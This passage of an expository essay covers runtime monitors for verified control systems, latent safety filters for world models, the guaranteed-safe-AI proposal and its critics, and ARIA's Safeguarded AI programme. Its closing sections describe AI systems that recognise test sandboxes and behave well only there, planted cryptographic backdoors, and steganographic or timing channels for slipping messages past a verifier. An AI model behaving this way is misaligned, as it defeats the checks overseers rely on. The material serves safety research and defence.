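Their running example is also a water tank. A controller chooses a flow f at least once every ε seconds, and the level x changes at the rate f. The controller may choose any flow from −1, which drains the tank, up to (m − x)/ε, which would fill it to its maximum level m in ε seconds. In this model the level provably stays between 0 and m.

To get the monitor, Mitsch and Platzer ask a theorem prover whether the model can go from one measured state to the next. The prover simplifies the question until only conditions on the measured numbers remain. If t is the time between the two measurements and x⁺ the new level, the conditions are

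$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\epsilon}, \qquad x^+ = x + f\,t, \qquad 0 \le t \le \epsilon, \qquad x \ge 0, \qquad x^+ \ge 0.$$

When two successive measurements satisfy the monitor's conditions, the model could have made the same transition. If every pair since the start passes, the model could have produced the whole run so far. The proof covers all such runs, so the current state is safe. The monitor therefore checks the theorem's assumption for the current run, one step at a time.

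No physical tank satisfies x⁺ = x + f t exactly, so Mitsch and Platzer add sensor error, clock drift and flow disturbances to the model and derive a more tolerant monitor from the enlarged model. The team must also prove the enlarged model safe, so the monitor tolerates only deviations that the proof allows for.

This test of the plant is the model monitor. ModelPlex also produces a controller monitor, which checks each command before it reaches the valve, and a prediction monitor, which checks whether a deviation of a given size could make the next state unsafe. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares them with Simplex, an older design that switches from an untrusted controller to a reliable one. Simplex monitors check the controller's decisions, while ModelPlex also checks the rest of the model. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues extended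 the chain of proofs to the executable program and tried the result on ordinary robot hardware. Their proofs do not establish that the physical surroundings match the model, so the monitors check that during the run.

### One step on the tank

A monitor for a surrogate can be simpler, because the software can run the surrogate on the last measurement. The tolerance should come from the proof. The tank's proof survives any one-step error up to 2 cm, so the monitor should react to anything larger. Take the tank with the hidden float valve, which adds 5 cm per step above 1.2 m, at the moment when the gauge shows 1.244 m:

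1. Predict. The surrogate gives 0.8 × 1.244 + 0.3 = 1.295 m for the next reading.
2. Observe. One step later the gauge shows 1.345 m.
3. Compare. The difference is 5 cm, and the tolerance is 2 cm.
4. Continue or switch. A difference of 2 cm or less would have left the controller in charge. Here the monitor shuts the controlled inlet and opens the emergency drain.

The water is still 25.5 cm below the rim. Under the old controller, it would overflow five steps later, so if the fallback works, it can start up to four steps late and still prevent the overflow.

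Whether the fallback works depends on the drain. If the drain lowers the level by 10 cm per step while the float valve adds 5 cm, the level is back below 1.2 m after three steps. If the drain is half blocked and removes only 3 cm, the level rises by 2 cm per step and the tank overflows 13 steps after the alarm. The fallback's safety therefore depends on a model of the drain, which the team is using just after learning that its model of the tank was wrong. Testing the drain at high water levels would help. Some other plants have no fallback this simple. Stopping an insulin pump, for example, protects a patient from low blood sugar but not from high blood sugar.

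### Late alarms and bad gauges

The monitor fired after the float valve had added water. If the valve had added 40 cm, the first reading to reveal it would have been about 1.7 m, which is over the rim. In Mitsch and Platzer's simulation, the controller runs every 2 seconds, and an unmodelled inflow starts at 12 seconds. The monitor detects it at 14 seconds, and the fallback keeps the tank safe because the inflow is small. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) has the same limit. According to the model, the fallback could recover if it acted when the violation started.

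A guarantee therefore needs a limit on how far the plant can deviate from the surrogate's prediction in one step, and the prediction monitor uses that limit. Suppose the tank's next level can be up to 20 cm higher than predicted. The monitor must then intervene whenever the surrogate predicts a level above 1.4 m, which happens once the current level passes 1.375 m. A tank that follows the surrogate exactly reaches that level after seven steps, so the monitor would interrupt a run in which nothing is wrong.

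An alarm on the validity region can go off earlier than one on the model's error. The records for this tank stop at 1.2 m, so the reading of 1.244 m is outside them one step before the error appears. This alarm also keeps the tank from storing more than 1.2 m of water until someone takes measurements above that level.

All these monitors depend on an accurate gauge. With the gauge that reads 12 cm too low, the monitor would not react while the tank overflows. Noise causes false alarms. If each reading can be off by 1 cm, the two readings in a comparison can shift the apparent error by 1.8 cm. To catch every true error above 2 cm, the monitor would have to react to apparent errors above 0.2 cm, and noise alone would trigger it on most steps. The team then needs a better gauge or a proof that tolerates a larger error.

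### Checking a neural controller before it runs

A controller monitor can also serve as a specification. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from control rules already proved safe for a plant given by equations. In their cruise-control example, the rules allow full braking at any time and other accelerations only when the gap and speed meet certain conditions. ModelPlex, which is based on differential dynamic logic, turns the rules into a formula that specifies which accelerations are allowed in each state. A verifier then checks whether the network's output satisfies this formula in every state of an invariant set for the rules.

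If it does, the safety proof covers the network for all time, and nobody has to compute a reachable set. The formulas contain products of variables, so they wrote a tool that approximates the products and then checks exactly any cases the approximation leaves undecided.

The tool checked eight networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, one for each previous advisory. For intruders in level flight, it proved two networks safe and found failures in the other six. In one failure, the pilot is told to climb and then to descend, and the two aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. The tool found these failures using equations for the aircraft's motion, so a team would still have to replay them on a better simulator.

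If a network passes verification, the controller monitor will find no violations in the states that the proof covers, but the model monitor is still useful. The cruise-control model assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed. If that car brakes, the network may choose an acceleration that the rules allow but that still causes a collision. The model monitor would detect that the gap is shrinking faster than the equations predict, perhaps in time to brake.

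### Widening the margin during the run

Switching to a fallback at the first mismatch is drastic when the model is always slightly wrong, as learned world models are. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, let the size of recent errors decide how cautious a latent safety filter should be. At each step their filter

1. infers the robot's latent state from the new camera image and measures its distance from the predicted one,
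2. sets a radius from the distances so far, up to a fixed maximum,
3. searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction for the one with the worst safety score V,
4. allows the proposed action if that worst score is above a threshold, and otherwise hands over to a backup policy.

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a form of conformal prediction that enlarges the radius after an error falls outside it and lets it shrink when errors stay inside. Before there is any data, the filter uses the maximum radius.

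In one test, a simulated car enters a slippery zone that makes it 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The filter of Seo and colleagues, which measures how much the predictions of several networks differ, does not detect the change because the networks all make the same wrong prediction. The measured error rises sharply, and Cao and Bansal's filter steers the car away from the obstacle.

Seo and colleagues also ran 480 replays on a robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images were ten steps old, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of three older filters. It also did well when someone jerked the tomato out of the pan. The replays used recorded action sequences, so they don't show how a policy that reacts to the filter would behave. In a simulated task with such a policy and errors added to the world model, their filter had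 the fewest failures but often left the task unfinished.

Cao and Bansal prove a coverage guarantee, which limits the share of steps in a run whose error exceeds the radius. In their simulation settings, this share is at most 0.3 + 17/T with at least 95% probability, where T is the number of steps. That limit allows 47 steps outside the radius in a 100-step run. The settings on the physical arm give a limit of 0.45 + 17/T with 75% probability, or about 56 of every 100 steps in a ten-second run. The actual errors may be much smaller, but the theorem would still hold if all the misses fell in the second before a failure.

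The guarantee also covers distances in the latent space, not accidents. V is learned, so it can be wrong inside the radius. The theorem assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which can fail as soon as the filter intervenes and the robot makes recovery moves that are missing from the calibration data. Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee.

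### Safe actions that a filter refuses

A filter that refuses every action never accepts a dangerous one, so the rate at which a filter accepts dangerous actions should be reported with the rate at which it refuses safe ones. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured both rates for three filter designs in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. In their simulated maze, a planner pushes a ball towards a goal, and a block stands at a random position that only the camera shows. When the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. They set each filter's threshold by conformal calibration so that the filter accepts about 2% of the actions that lead to a collision.

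| What the filter reads | Hazards accepted | Hazards due to the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's latent state | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| The latent state of a world model also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

Without a filter the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all its episodes ended in a collision. With the separate encoder 7% did. (That run used a slightly different classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions.)

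The first filter does badly because the world model's latent state leaves out the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block is, and the same push is safe in one scene and causes a collision in the other. In every pair, the filter either accepted the push in both scenes or refused it in both. It has to refuse many safe pushes to accept few hazards, and it still accepts 15% of the hazards that the block causes. The 2% limit holds for hazards on average, so the rate for one kind of hazard can be much higher.

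A filter like Cao and Bansal's would probably not detect such a block either. If the encoder leaves the block out, it is missing from both the predicted and the observed latent state, and the distance between them stays small.

Stricter limits make the filters refuse more safe actions. With a limit of 0.2% instead of 2%, the first filter refuses 67% of safe actions and the one with the separate encoder refuses 28%. These figures come from one maze, and Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, so the 2% may not hold for the actions a planner proposes. The guarantee also requires that braking is safe. They checked this in 2,500 simulated runs, but such a check is much easier for a ball in a maze than for a car on a motorway.

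### What the final claim should contain

Suppose the tank's owner removes the float valve, and the team then fixes the controller and runs the tank 59 times for 50 steps. Each starting level is a random draw between 0 and 1 m. The gauge is accurate to 1 mm, and the largest one-step error it shows is 1.4 cm. The claim needs seven parts:

| Part | For the tank |
|---|---|
| System | This tank without its float valve, with the controller as tested |
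| Conditions | Random starting levels between 0 and 1 m; no inflow except through the controlled valve |
| Horizon | 50 steps |
| Proved | If the next level is always within 2 cm of 0.8 × level + 0.3, it never exceeds 1.6 m |
| Measured | With 95% confidence, at least 95% of runs have no one-step error above 1.4 cm on the gauge |
| Assumed | Later runs resemble the 59; the gauge stays accurate; the water doesn't peak between readings; overflow is the only harm that matters |
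| Monitored | The one-step error, with an alarm at 1.8 cm that shuts the inlet and opens the drain; the team has tested this from 1.5 m |

Under these conditions and assumptions, we can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of 50-step runs end without an overflow. The proof has no time limit, but the claim is limited to 50 steps because the measurements cover only 50. The alarm is set at 1.8 cm instead of 2 cm because the gauge can be off by almost 2 mm.

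Fifty-nine safe runs alone would support the same percentage. The proof adds that the tank can't overflow unless the prediction is off by more than 2 cm at some step, so the alarm uses that threshold. The alarm also tests the claim, because if it goes off in clearly more than one run in 20, later runs don't resemble the 59 and the team has to measure again. Mitsch and Platzer likewise read frequent violations as a sign that the model needs revising.

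The conditions need monitoring too, because a change in them may not be visible in the error until it is too late. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers validated for certain visibility and road conditions. While driving, the car has to keep checking whether those conditions still hold and assess how any change affects safety. For the tank, it is enough to block startup above 1 m and inspect the pipes occasionally.

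"Formal verification proves that the tank cannot overflow" overstates the result. The theorem is about a formula with a 2 cm tolerance, not the physical tank. The sentence also omits the starting levels and time horizon for which the theorem holds, and the one run in 20 that the measurements do not cover.

The claim "The tank is safe even if the model is wrong, because a monitor switches to a fallback" is false if the gauge drifts, a burst pipe fills the tank within one step, or the drain is blocked. It may be more dangerous than a claim that sounds less careful, because people may use it to justify skipping the measurements.

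The proof is about a formula, but the team has measured how far this tank departs from it, and the largest departure in 59 runs was within what the proof allows. Saying "The proof is only about a formula, so it is no evidence about the tank" therefore understates the result. Someone who accepted that wording would have no reason to prefer this controller to one that nobody has analysed, and might also switch off the alarm.

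## What guaranteed safe AI asks of a world model

The claim about the tank combines a theorem about a formula with measurements of one machine. In 2024 a group of AI researchers proposed making claims of a similar form about AI systems in general, including highly autonomous ones. Their family of approaches, called guaranteed safe AI, needs three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world (a surrogate is a narrow example). A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

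Guaranteed safe AI needs a world model, as a collision proof needs a model of the car, because harm usually happens outside the computer. Without a world model, a verifier could prove that a medical chatbot never names a certain drug, but not that its advice won't harm patients who follow it. The AI system can stay a black box because its outputs must pass the verifier before they reach the world.

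In the formal version, a policy π chooses actions, a world model m predicts their consequences, and a specification ψ assigns the pair a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that no accident happens. The verifier computes or bounds ψ(π, m), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result is in a permitted range. For the tank, π is the controller and m is the formula with its 2 cm tolerance. The real tank doesn't appear in ψ(π, m), so the guarantee applies to the tank only as far as m describes it accurately.

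### Six levels of world model

The proponents rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if built successfully, ignoring how hard it would be to build. The examples in the last column come from the control studies discussed so far, and some fit only roughly.

| Level | World model | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions stay implicit in the training data | A controller that engineers only train and test on the machine |
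| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The glucose networks; Ha and Schmidhuber's learned game |
| 2 | Machine-generated probabilistic models of cause and effect, tested by whether they give enough weight to models that people wrote | None |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The hand-written racing-car model |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics | None; Mathiesen and colleagues' networks are sound abstractions of engineers' equations |
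| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that a controller never commands more than full throttle |

Most surrogates are at Level 1. The proponents warn that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations, as the tank's surrogate was at depths above 1.2 m. They expect one system to mix levels, such as Level 5 for its sensors and a lower level for its interactions with people.

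"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" would place a hand-written model at Level 4 or 5, because the engineers who wrote it understand its assumptions and know where it stops applying. That seems generous, since Ivanov and colleagues wrote their sensing model by hand and it left out the reflections that caused the cars to crash.

Writing a world model by hand may be impossible for systems that deal with economies, ecosystems or many people. The proponents suggest having a language model write it as a probabilistic program, which people can read. They would place such a program at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. A more ambitious idea is to derive models from physics, whose laws are extremely accurate in the conditions where today's AI operates. The specification would then also require the system to stay within those conditions. The main obstacle is the computing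 needed to produce and verify such a model.

### Known and unknown odds

A world model can include uncertainty, which the verifier should take into account. If the odds are known, or someone is willing to estimate them, the uncertainty is Bayesian and the model can use probabilities. If nobody can estimate the odds, the uncertainty is Knightian and the model lists the possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities. The formal definition allows both, because under it a world model returns a set of probability distributions for each state and action.

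The tank with the neighbour's pump overflows from its settled level of 1.45 m if the pump runs for two steps in a row. If the pump runs in each step with a probability of 10%, independently of the other steps, the chance of an overflow in the next two steps is 1%. If the neighbour only knows that the probability is between 5% and 20%, the verifier has to use the worst case, which gives 4%. If nobody knows anything about the pump, the verifier has to assume that it may run in both steps, so it can't certify the tank.

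The proponents suggest modelling people without assigning probabilities to their actions. They doubt anyone could make an accurate model of human behaviour readable, because it would be so complex. The world model would instead contain a set of things people might do, and the specification would have to hold for all of them. Hardly any driving policy would pass if the set included drivers who swerve into the nearest car at random, but the certificate doesn't cover such drivers if the set leaves them out.

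Bayesian methods can also express uncertainty about the world model. Suppose a modeller considers two theories of the tank. In one, the usual rule holds everywhere. In the other, which the modeller initially gives a probability of 2%, a float valve opens above 1.2 m. Records that stop at 1.2 m fit both theories equally well, so the valve's probability stays at 2%. The combined model then gives a 2% probability of overflow in a long run, where the surrogate predicted none. But this figure depends on the modeller's initial guess, and someone who never thinks of a valve gives it a probability of zero. Exact calculations of this kind usually need too much computation, so the proponents point to neural networks and sampling methods that approximate them and improve with more computation.

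They also give a simple formula for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model should meet it in the world with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

Here ε is a probability, whereas the tank's e was the size of an error. With an ε of 0.1% and 100 steps, the result is about 90%. By the rule for zero failures, showing that ε is at most 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent steps without a wrong prediction. A system that takes a million steps needs an ε of about one in a hundred million to reach 99%.

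### Checking the world model

The proponents want people to be able to audit a world model, which is one reason they prefer programs and causal models to network weights. They suggest favouring theories that a machine can translate into ordinary language and back with little loss. Auditors can also compare a learned model with the scientific literature, and one that assigns almost no probability to well-established models is suspect. Each part of the model should come with a statement of where it applies and how uncertain it is.

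Their other checks take place during operation and include a run-time monitor with a backup system, as on the tank. Operators can also approve an AI system for a limited period and shut it down unless it passes verification again. A shorter period makes verification easier, because the proof has fewer steps to cover.

None of the audits supplies a value for ε, which has to come from measurements.

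### The case against relying on tests

The proponents also rank verification methods, from no guarantee at Level 0 to a proof that people can read at Level 10. Levels 1 to 7 consist of tests, which become more systematic as the level rises. At Level 7, an automated search starts with the inputs judged most likely to cause problems and would cover every possible input only if it ran forever. When such a search stops, nobody knows how much it has missed. Level 8 adds a formula for what remains uncovered after a finite time, and Level 9 adds a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. The proponents consider these top levels necessary for strong guarantees. They also want less demanding tests, because nobody knows when AI systems will become dangerous enough to need a proof.

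An alternative is to extract an understandable program from the AI system and verify that directly, without a separate world model. Proponents of modelling the world argue that the world may be simpler than the program. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is much more complicated. They concede that which approach is easier in a given field is an empirical question.

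They also expect to save work, because a developer has to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new AI system but could reuse a specification and a verification method. How much work this saves depends on the world model, which also has to be accurate for whatever the new system does. The tank's calibration, for example, stopped being valid as soon as the owner raised the water setting.

Another argument is that a written world model and specification would let regulators and the public challenge the assumptions behind an AI system's safety case, as a nuclear regulator can challenge those in a plant operator's safety assessment. Certificates could also help states or companies that don't trust each other reach agreements, much as inspections made some nuclear treaties possible. Both benefits require the parties to agree on the world model, which a certificate can't ensure.

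### What the proponents consider feasible

The proponents sketch eight applications, of which the table shows four.

| Problem | Specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Translating programs from C to Rust | Same behaviour, and none of the listed kinds of security flaw | Limits on the program's inputs; what an attacker can do |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Reject sequences that could help make pathogens or toxins, accept beneficial ones | How molecular structure relates to disease |
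| Self-driving cars | A ranked set of driving rules, with a smaller set for the backup system | The car, the weather, the road and the people on it, partly learned from data |
| Stabilising the climate | A stable climate and healthy ecosystems | The climate's response to each intervention |

The world model for translating code is small because a program's meaning is already mathematical. A world model for the climate would have to predict the effects of interventions nobody has tried.

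The proponents think some narrower projects could succeed soon because they need little modelling. Examples include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. How much modelling the synthesiser needs depends on its specification. A proof that it refuses every sequence on a fixed list only has to cover the machine's software and hardware, but a proof that it refuses everything harmful also needs a theory of which molecules cause disease.

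### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple, one of the proponents, was the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In an announcement by ARIA (2024), he said that scientific world models and mathematical proofs could give AI the kind of safety assurance people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The example was the electricity grid, which cost £7 billion to balance in 2022/23.

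The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, ARIA wanted to show that frontier AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. Nine teams were starting on the applications part in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

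In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why he stopped the machine-learning part of the plan shortly before applications closed. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought most of the abilities this part was meant to develop would soon exist anyway. The £18 million set aside for it went to the tools. ARIA later cancelled the second funding round for physical applications but let first-round projects finish. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

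By late 2026, the programme was divided into tools and cybersecurity applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight new projects, sharing £22 million, that will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and ARIA has not yet shown that a large physical system can run under a gatekeeper.

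The new focus is on problems where a world model is easiest to get right. For a firewall, the model consists mostly of a processor, a programming language and assumptions about attackers. It can still be wrong, but people designed the processor and the language to follow written rules, which is not true of the weather or a patient. Ammann's thesis keeps physical systems as a later aim, and its mathematical framework is meant to handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. The tools should also check during operation whether observations fit the model. For models of the climate or the economy, Ammann suggests that verification may have to shift from correctness to consistency, a term close to the one Smith proposed in 1985.

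Some of the earlier work was directly on world models. One ARIA team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built mathematical models of the processes.

### Proofs about rules that an agent has learned

Three publications from 2026 try to obtain a world model that a proof can use. In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) have an AI agent work out the rules of ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games that reveal neither their rules nor their goals. The agent tries actions and writes its guesses as small Python programs, each with a test of whether an observed move agrees with the guess. If a recorded move contradicts a guess, the agent must revise or withdraw it before exploring further. Over 25 games, the agent recorded 742 guesses and withdrew 143.

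The agent then merges overlapping rules and translates the result into Lean, a proof assistant whose small core, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. In one game, buttons move coloured tiles, and the player wins when every slot holds a tile of the matching colour. The agent found that the buttons only rearrange tiles, so the number of tiles of each colour never changes. If someone recolours the only yellow tile, the level becomes impossible, and Lean can confirm this without trying any sequence of presses.

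Other proofs concern a limited budget of actions. The agent looks for a function V that estimates the least remaining cost from each state w. For every legal move a from w to a new state w′, it must satisfy

$$V(w) \le \text{cost}(w,a) + V(w'),$$

and V must be at most zero at the goal. Adding these inequalities along any winning sequence shows that the whole sequence costs at least V of the starting state. If that exceeds the budget, no win is possible under the rules in the model, including by sequences that the agent never tried.

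Pan and colleagues tested this on two levels whose budgets they had set just below the cheapest win. In all six runs, the agent produced a complete proof that the level was impossible. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, with coding tools but without this method, produced no proof in twelve runs. But only four of the agent's six lower bounds matched the true minimum cost. In the other two runs, the kernel accepted a valid proof about incorrect rules, and the game allowed a win below the proven bound. Winning was still impossible within the budget, which was below the true minimum. With a slightly larger budget, the agent could have used the same proof to conclude that a winnable level was impossible.

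After the researchers told the agent that a win below its bound existed, it revised its rules and got all six bounds right. The researchers could tell it this because they knew the true minimum. An agent in an environment that nobody understands would have to find such a win itself.

For their proofs to carry over to the game, Pan and colleagues require the model to be a "sufficient cover", meaning that it can reproduce every optimal winning sequence of the game step by step. If the game could be won, the model would contain an optimal win, and a proof that the model has no win would be false. This condition is weaker than the one in the tank example, where the abstraction had to contain every run, but someone still has to establish that it holds. For a variant of the tile puzzle, the researchers had the game's own program, which is the equivalent of having the plant's equations. They used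 it to list all 52,500 moves between the game's 7,500 configurations, and Lean checked the proof against that list.

Without such a list, only further play can test the cover. The researchers froze the rules for three games and tried them on new screens. For two games, the rules accepted every valid move. For the third, they accepted between 99.47% and 99.95%, so they wrongly ruled out up to about one valid move in 190. If such a move belongs to an optimal win, the cover fails. These games are also deterministic, whereas a physical system would add noise that the proofs don't handle.

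### World models written as programs

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) starts from rules that a person already knows. The person describes a small world, such as a hospital queue, in plain language, and a language model writes a program that computes the next state. The software accepts the program if it has the right form and runs on a set of test cases without breaking conditions the person declared. A second language model can also review the program.

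This process shows that the program meets the declared conditions on the test cases. It doesn't prove a theorem about the program, despite the word "verified" in the title, and Schwoebel and colleagues say that passing the checks doesn't make the program equal to the true dynamics. Suppose the language model received the correct rule for the tank but wrote 0.08 instead of 0.8. The program would still keep the level between zero and the rim, so it would pass if those were the only conditions. In the paper's tests with a small language model, the checks similarly accepted every program it wrote, though none was right in every case.

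With better generators, the accepted programs exactly matched a hand-written reference program in all 24 runs of 20 steps on three simulated worlds. A language model that predicted each next state directly made at least one error in every run. A predictor that is wrong in 5% of steps gets through 20 steps without an error only about 36% of the time. A fixed program doesn't make random errors that build up this way, but if it has a wrong rule, it repeats the mistake whenever the rule applies, and the error can grow as it did for the tank's surrogate.

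Schwoebel and colleagues built these worlds mainly to produce training examples. A language model trained on 128 worlds reached 40% accuracy on 60 unseen ones. With deliberately corrupted answers in the training data it reached 6%, so training on a world with wrong rules can be harmful. They limit their method to worlds whose state fits in a list of named values, and treat extracting those values from camera images or other raw observations as a separate problem. The remaining errors are therefore in the rules the person declared and in the measured state, and both have to be compared with the real system.

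### Verification while the agent learns

Delgrange proposes going further than the updated error estimates in the warehouse example by combining learning and proving in one loop. When the robot encounters something new, such as a blocked corridor, a language model writes a specification for the task and a small program that describes the situation. Existing software for probabilistic systems checks the program against the specification and returns any counterexample, which the language model uses to revise its work. The robot then acts on the result and collects observations, and the loop repeats.

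Each certificate in this loop would be about the language model's latest description of the warehouse. The robot would have to drive there, or hear from the people who work there, to learn whether the corridor is really blocked and whether forklifts use the detour.

Delgrange also wants to build on safe policy improvement, a method that keeps every model compatible with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is at least as good as the old one in all of them. The tank's records at its cautious setting of 0.23 are compatible with a float valve above 1.2 m. If the set of models includes such a valve, the method rejects the owner's higher setting, because the tank would overflow in that model. Existing versions need a lot of data and work only for small problems, and Delgrange notes that the extension to deep networks still has no practical algorithm that uses the world model to act.

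The loop would also let the language model change the specification, which is reasonable when a corridor is blocked, since the old task may have become impossible. But a language model that can rewrite both the program and the specification after each failed check could get a certificate by weakening the specification. Bagheri and colleagues loosened their glucose formulas by trial until some passed, but they knew what the formulas were for. A person who knows the warehouse should at least approve any change to the collision rules.

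## Which lessons from verified control apply to learned world models

For the warehouse robot, the game-playing agent and the tank, someone has to compare a model with the thing it describes. Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can do this for the world around a powerful AI system. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* both argue this. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) answers them. Control engineers have already met most of the disputed problems on machines small enough to measure, so their results help in judging the dispute.

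### A guarantee about a model

Dickson's main objection, close to the one Smith raised in 1985, is that a proof covers a simplified and uncertain description of the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but none about the physical landing, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a world model only moves the problem, because someone now has to convince him that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't.

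Ammann agrees that the guarantee is about a model, but says the model doesn't have to be exact. A model that predicts only "the temperature stays below 50" is right whether the temperature is 20 or 49. If every prediction is a range that contains the truth, the model is a sound overapproximation, and whatever a verifier proves about it also holds for the physical system. The tank's formula with its 2 cm tolerance works this way. Using ranges also answers Dickson's worry that a proof would need complete data about the world's initial state, since the tank's proof holds for any starting level between 0 and 1 m.

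The reply leaves open how anyone knows that the range contains the truth. Mathiesen and colleagues could prove it because they had the plant's equations, while the tank's team needed 59 runs and a gauge. Ammann's own example shows the difficulty. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation fitted to data. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. As Ammann points out, this approximation has no certified error bound. The example shows that a crude model can be good enough for table tennis, where a missed ball only loses a point.

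Widening the ranges until they surely contain the true values can also make the desired property impossible to prove. For example, the tank fails verification if the model allows the neighbour's pump to run at any time. Control researchers have built useful sound overapproximations for small systems with known equations, but nobody has produced one for a company or a hospital. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that such overapproximations are feasible. That is too strong for the small systems, but so far he has the stronger argument for companies and hospitals.

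Even if an AI system is dangerous, a world model accurate enough for a proof may be out of reach. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposed the approach, also argues that the scenarios people fear most involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that a world predictable enough for those plans is predictable enough for a world model. But an attacker has to predict only the results of the actions it takes, and it can change course when a prediction fails, whereas a proof has to bound what happens under every possible course of action. Ha and Schmidhuber's best agent, for example, trained in a model far too inaccurate to prove anything about the real game, yet it survived in that game about five times as long as random play.

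### Somewhere to replay a failure

When a verifier returns a counterexample, the control engineer replays it on a trusted simulator or runs its early, harmless steps on the plant. This is easier for software because a team can copy a server and attack the copy as often as it likes, and the copy runs the same program as the original.

Checking a model's predictions against the real system is harder for most physical and social systems. Ghosh observes that the most informative situations, such as faults and cascading failures, are ones a prudent operator won't create. A power company can't black out a region to check whether a predicted blackout would really happen. In an economy or an epidemic, even the first tests may do harm, because people react to them and nobody can restore the earlier state.

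An AI system, unlike a tank, may behave differently during the replay. Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests for this reason. A system could detect features that occur only in the test environment and behave well there. Someone could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without its trigger. Both problems affect replays too. For example, a safe replay in a sandbox may only mean that the system recognised the sandbox.

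Checking the AI system's outputs instead of the system itself removes part of this difficulty. If the system submits a fixed plan and the verifier finds a failure, the team can replay the plan without the system. But if the output is a controller that reads its surroundings, it may respond to signs of a test, and the team has to check its code for such responses.

### What a better optimiser finds

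As with the twenty tank controllers, trying more candidates against a flawed surrogate makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes. A capable AI system can try far more plans than an engineering team can, and it doesn't have to search at random.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. It gives the example of a robot approaching an obstacle hidden behind another object. If the model loses track of the obstacle, it predicts a clear path, the planner prefers that path, and the robot may then have too little time to stop. The survey also cites experiments in which better single-step prediction did not reliably lead to better control.

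They propose looking for decision-critical errors, meaning errors that change which plans count as feasible, the ranking of the safest plans, the action the planner picks or the predicted safety margin. Whether an error is critical depends on the choice the planner faces. The hidden float valve's 5 cm error is critical for an owner choosing between the tank settings 0.23 and 0.3, because it makes the higher setting unsafe. The same error changes nothing for an owner comparing 0.20 with 0.23, because the water never reaches the valve. Likewise, a model's stated uncertainty can be right on average but wrong for the plans that the planner selects.

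*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "predictive safety illusion" for the case where the world model itself serves as the safety check, so a confident wrong prediction makes an unsafe action look certified. The paper is mainly about attackers who could poison the training data or mislead a sensor to produce such a prediction. A control proof that allows for random noise gives no protection against an error that an attacker has chosen.

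The defenders want to limit how much the AI system can choose. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Where that requirement is too strict, the designers could limit the number of acceptable answers. A choice among 1,024 of them conveys ten bits. This is a good defence against steganography, where a system hides a message or a harmful effect inside a solution that looks innocent. However, as a reader of her post points out, a system could also send information through the time or energy it takes to answer.

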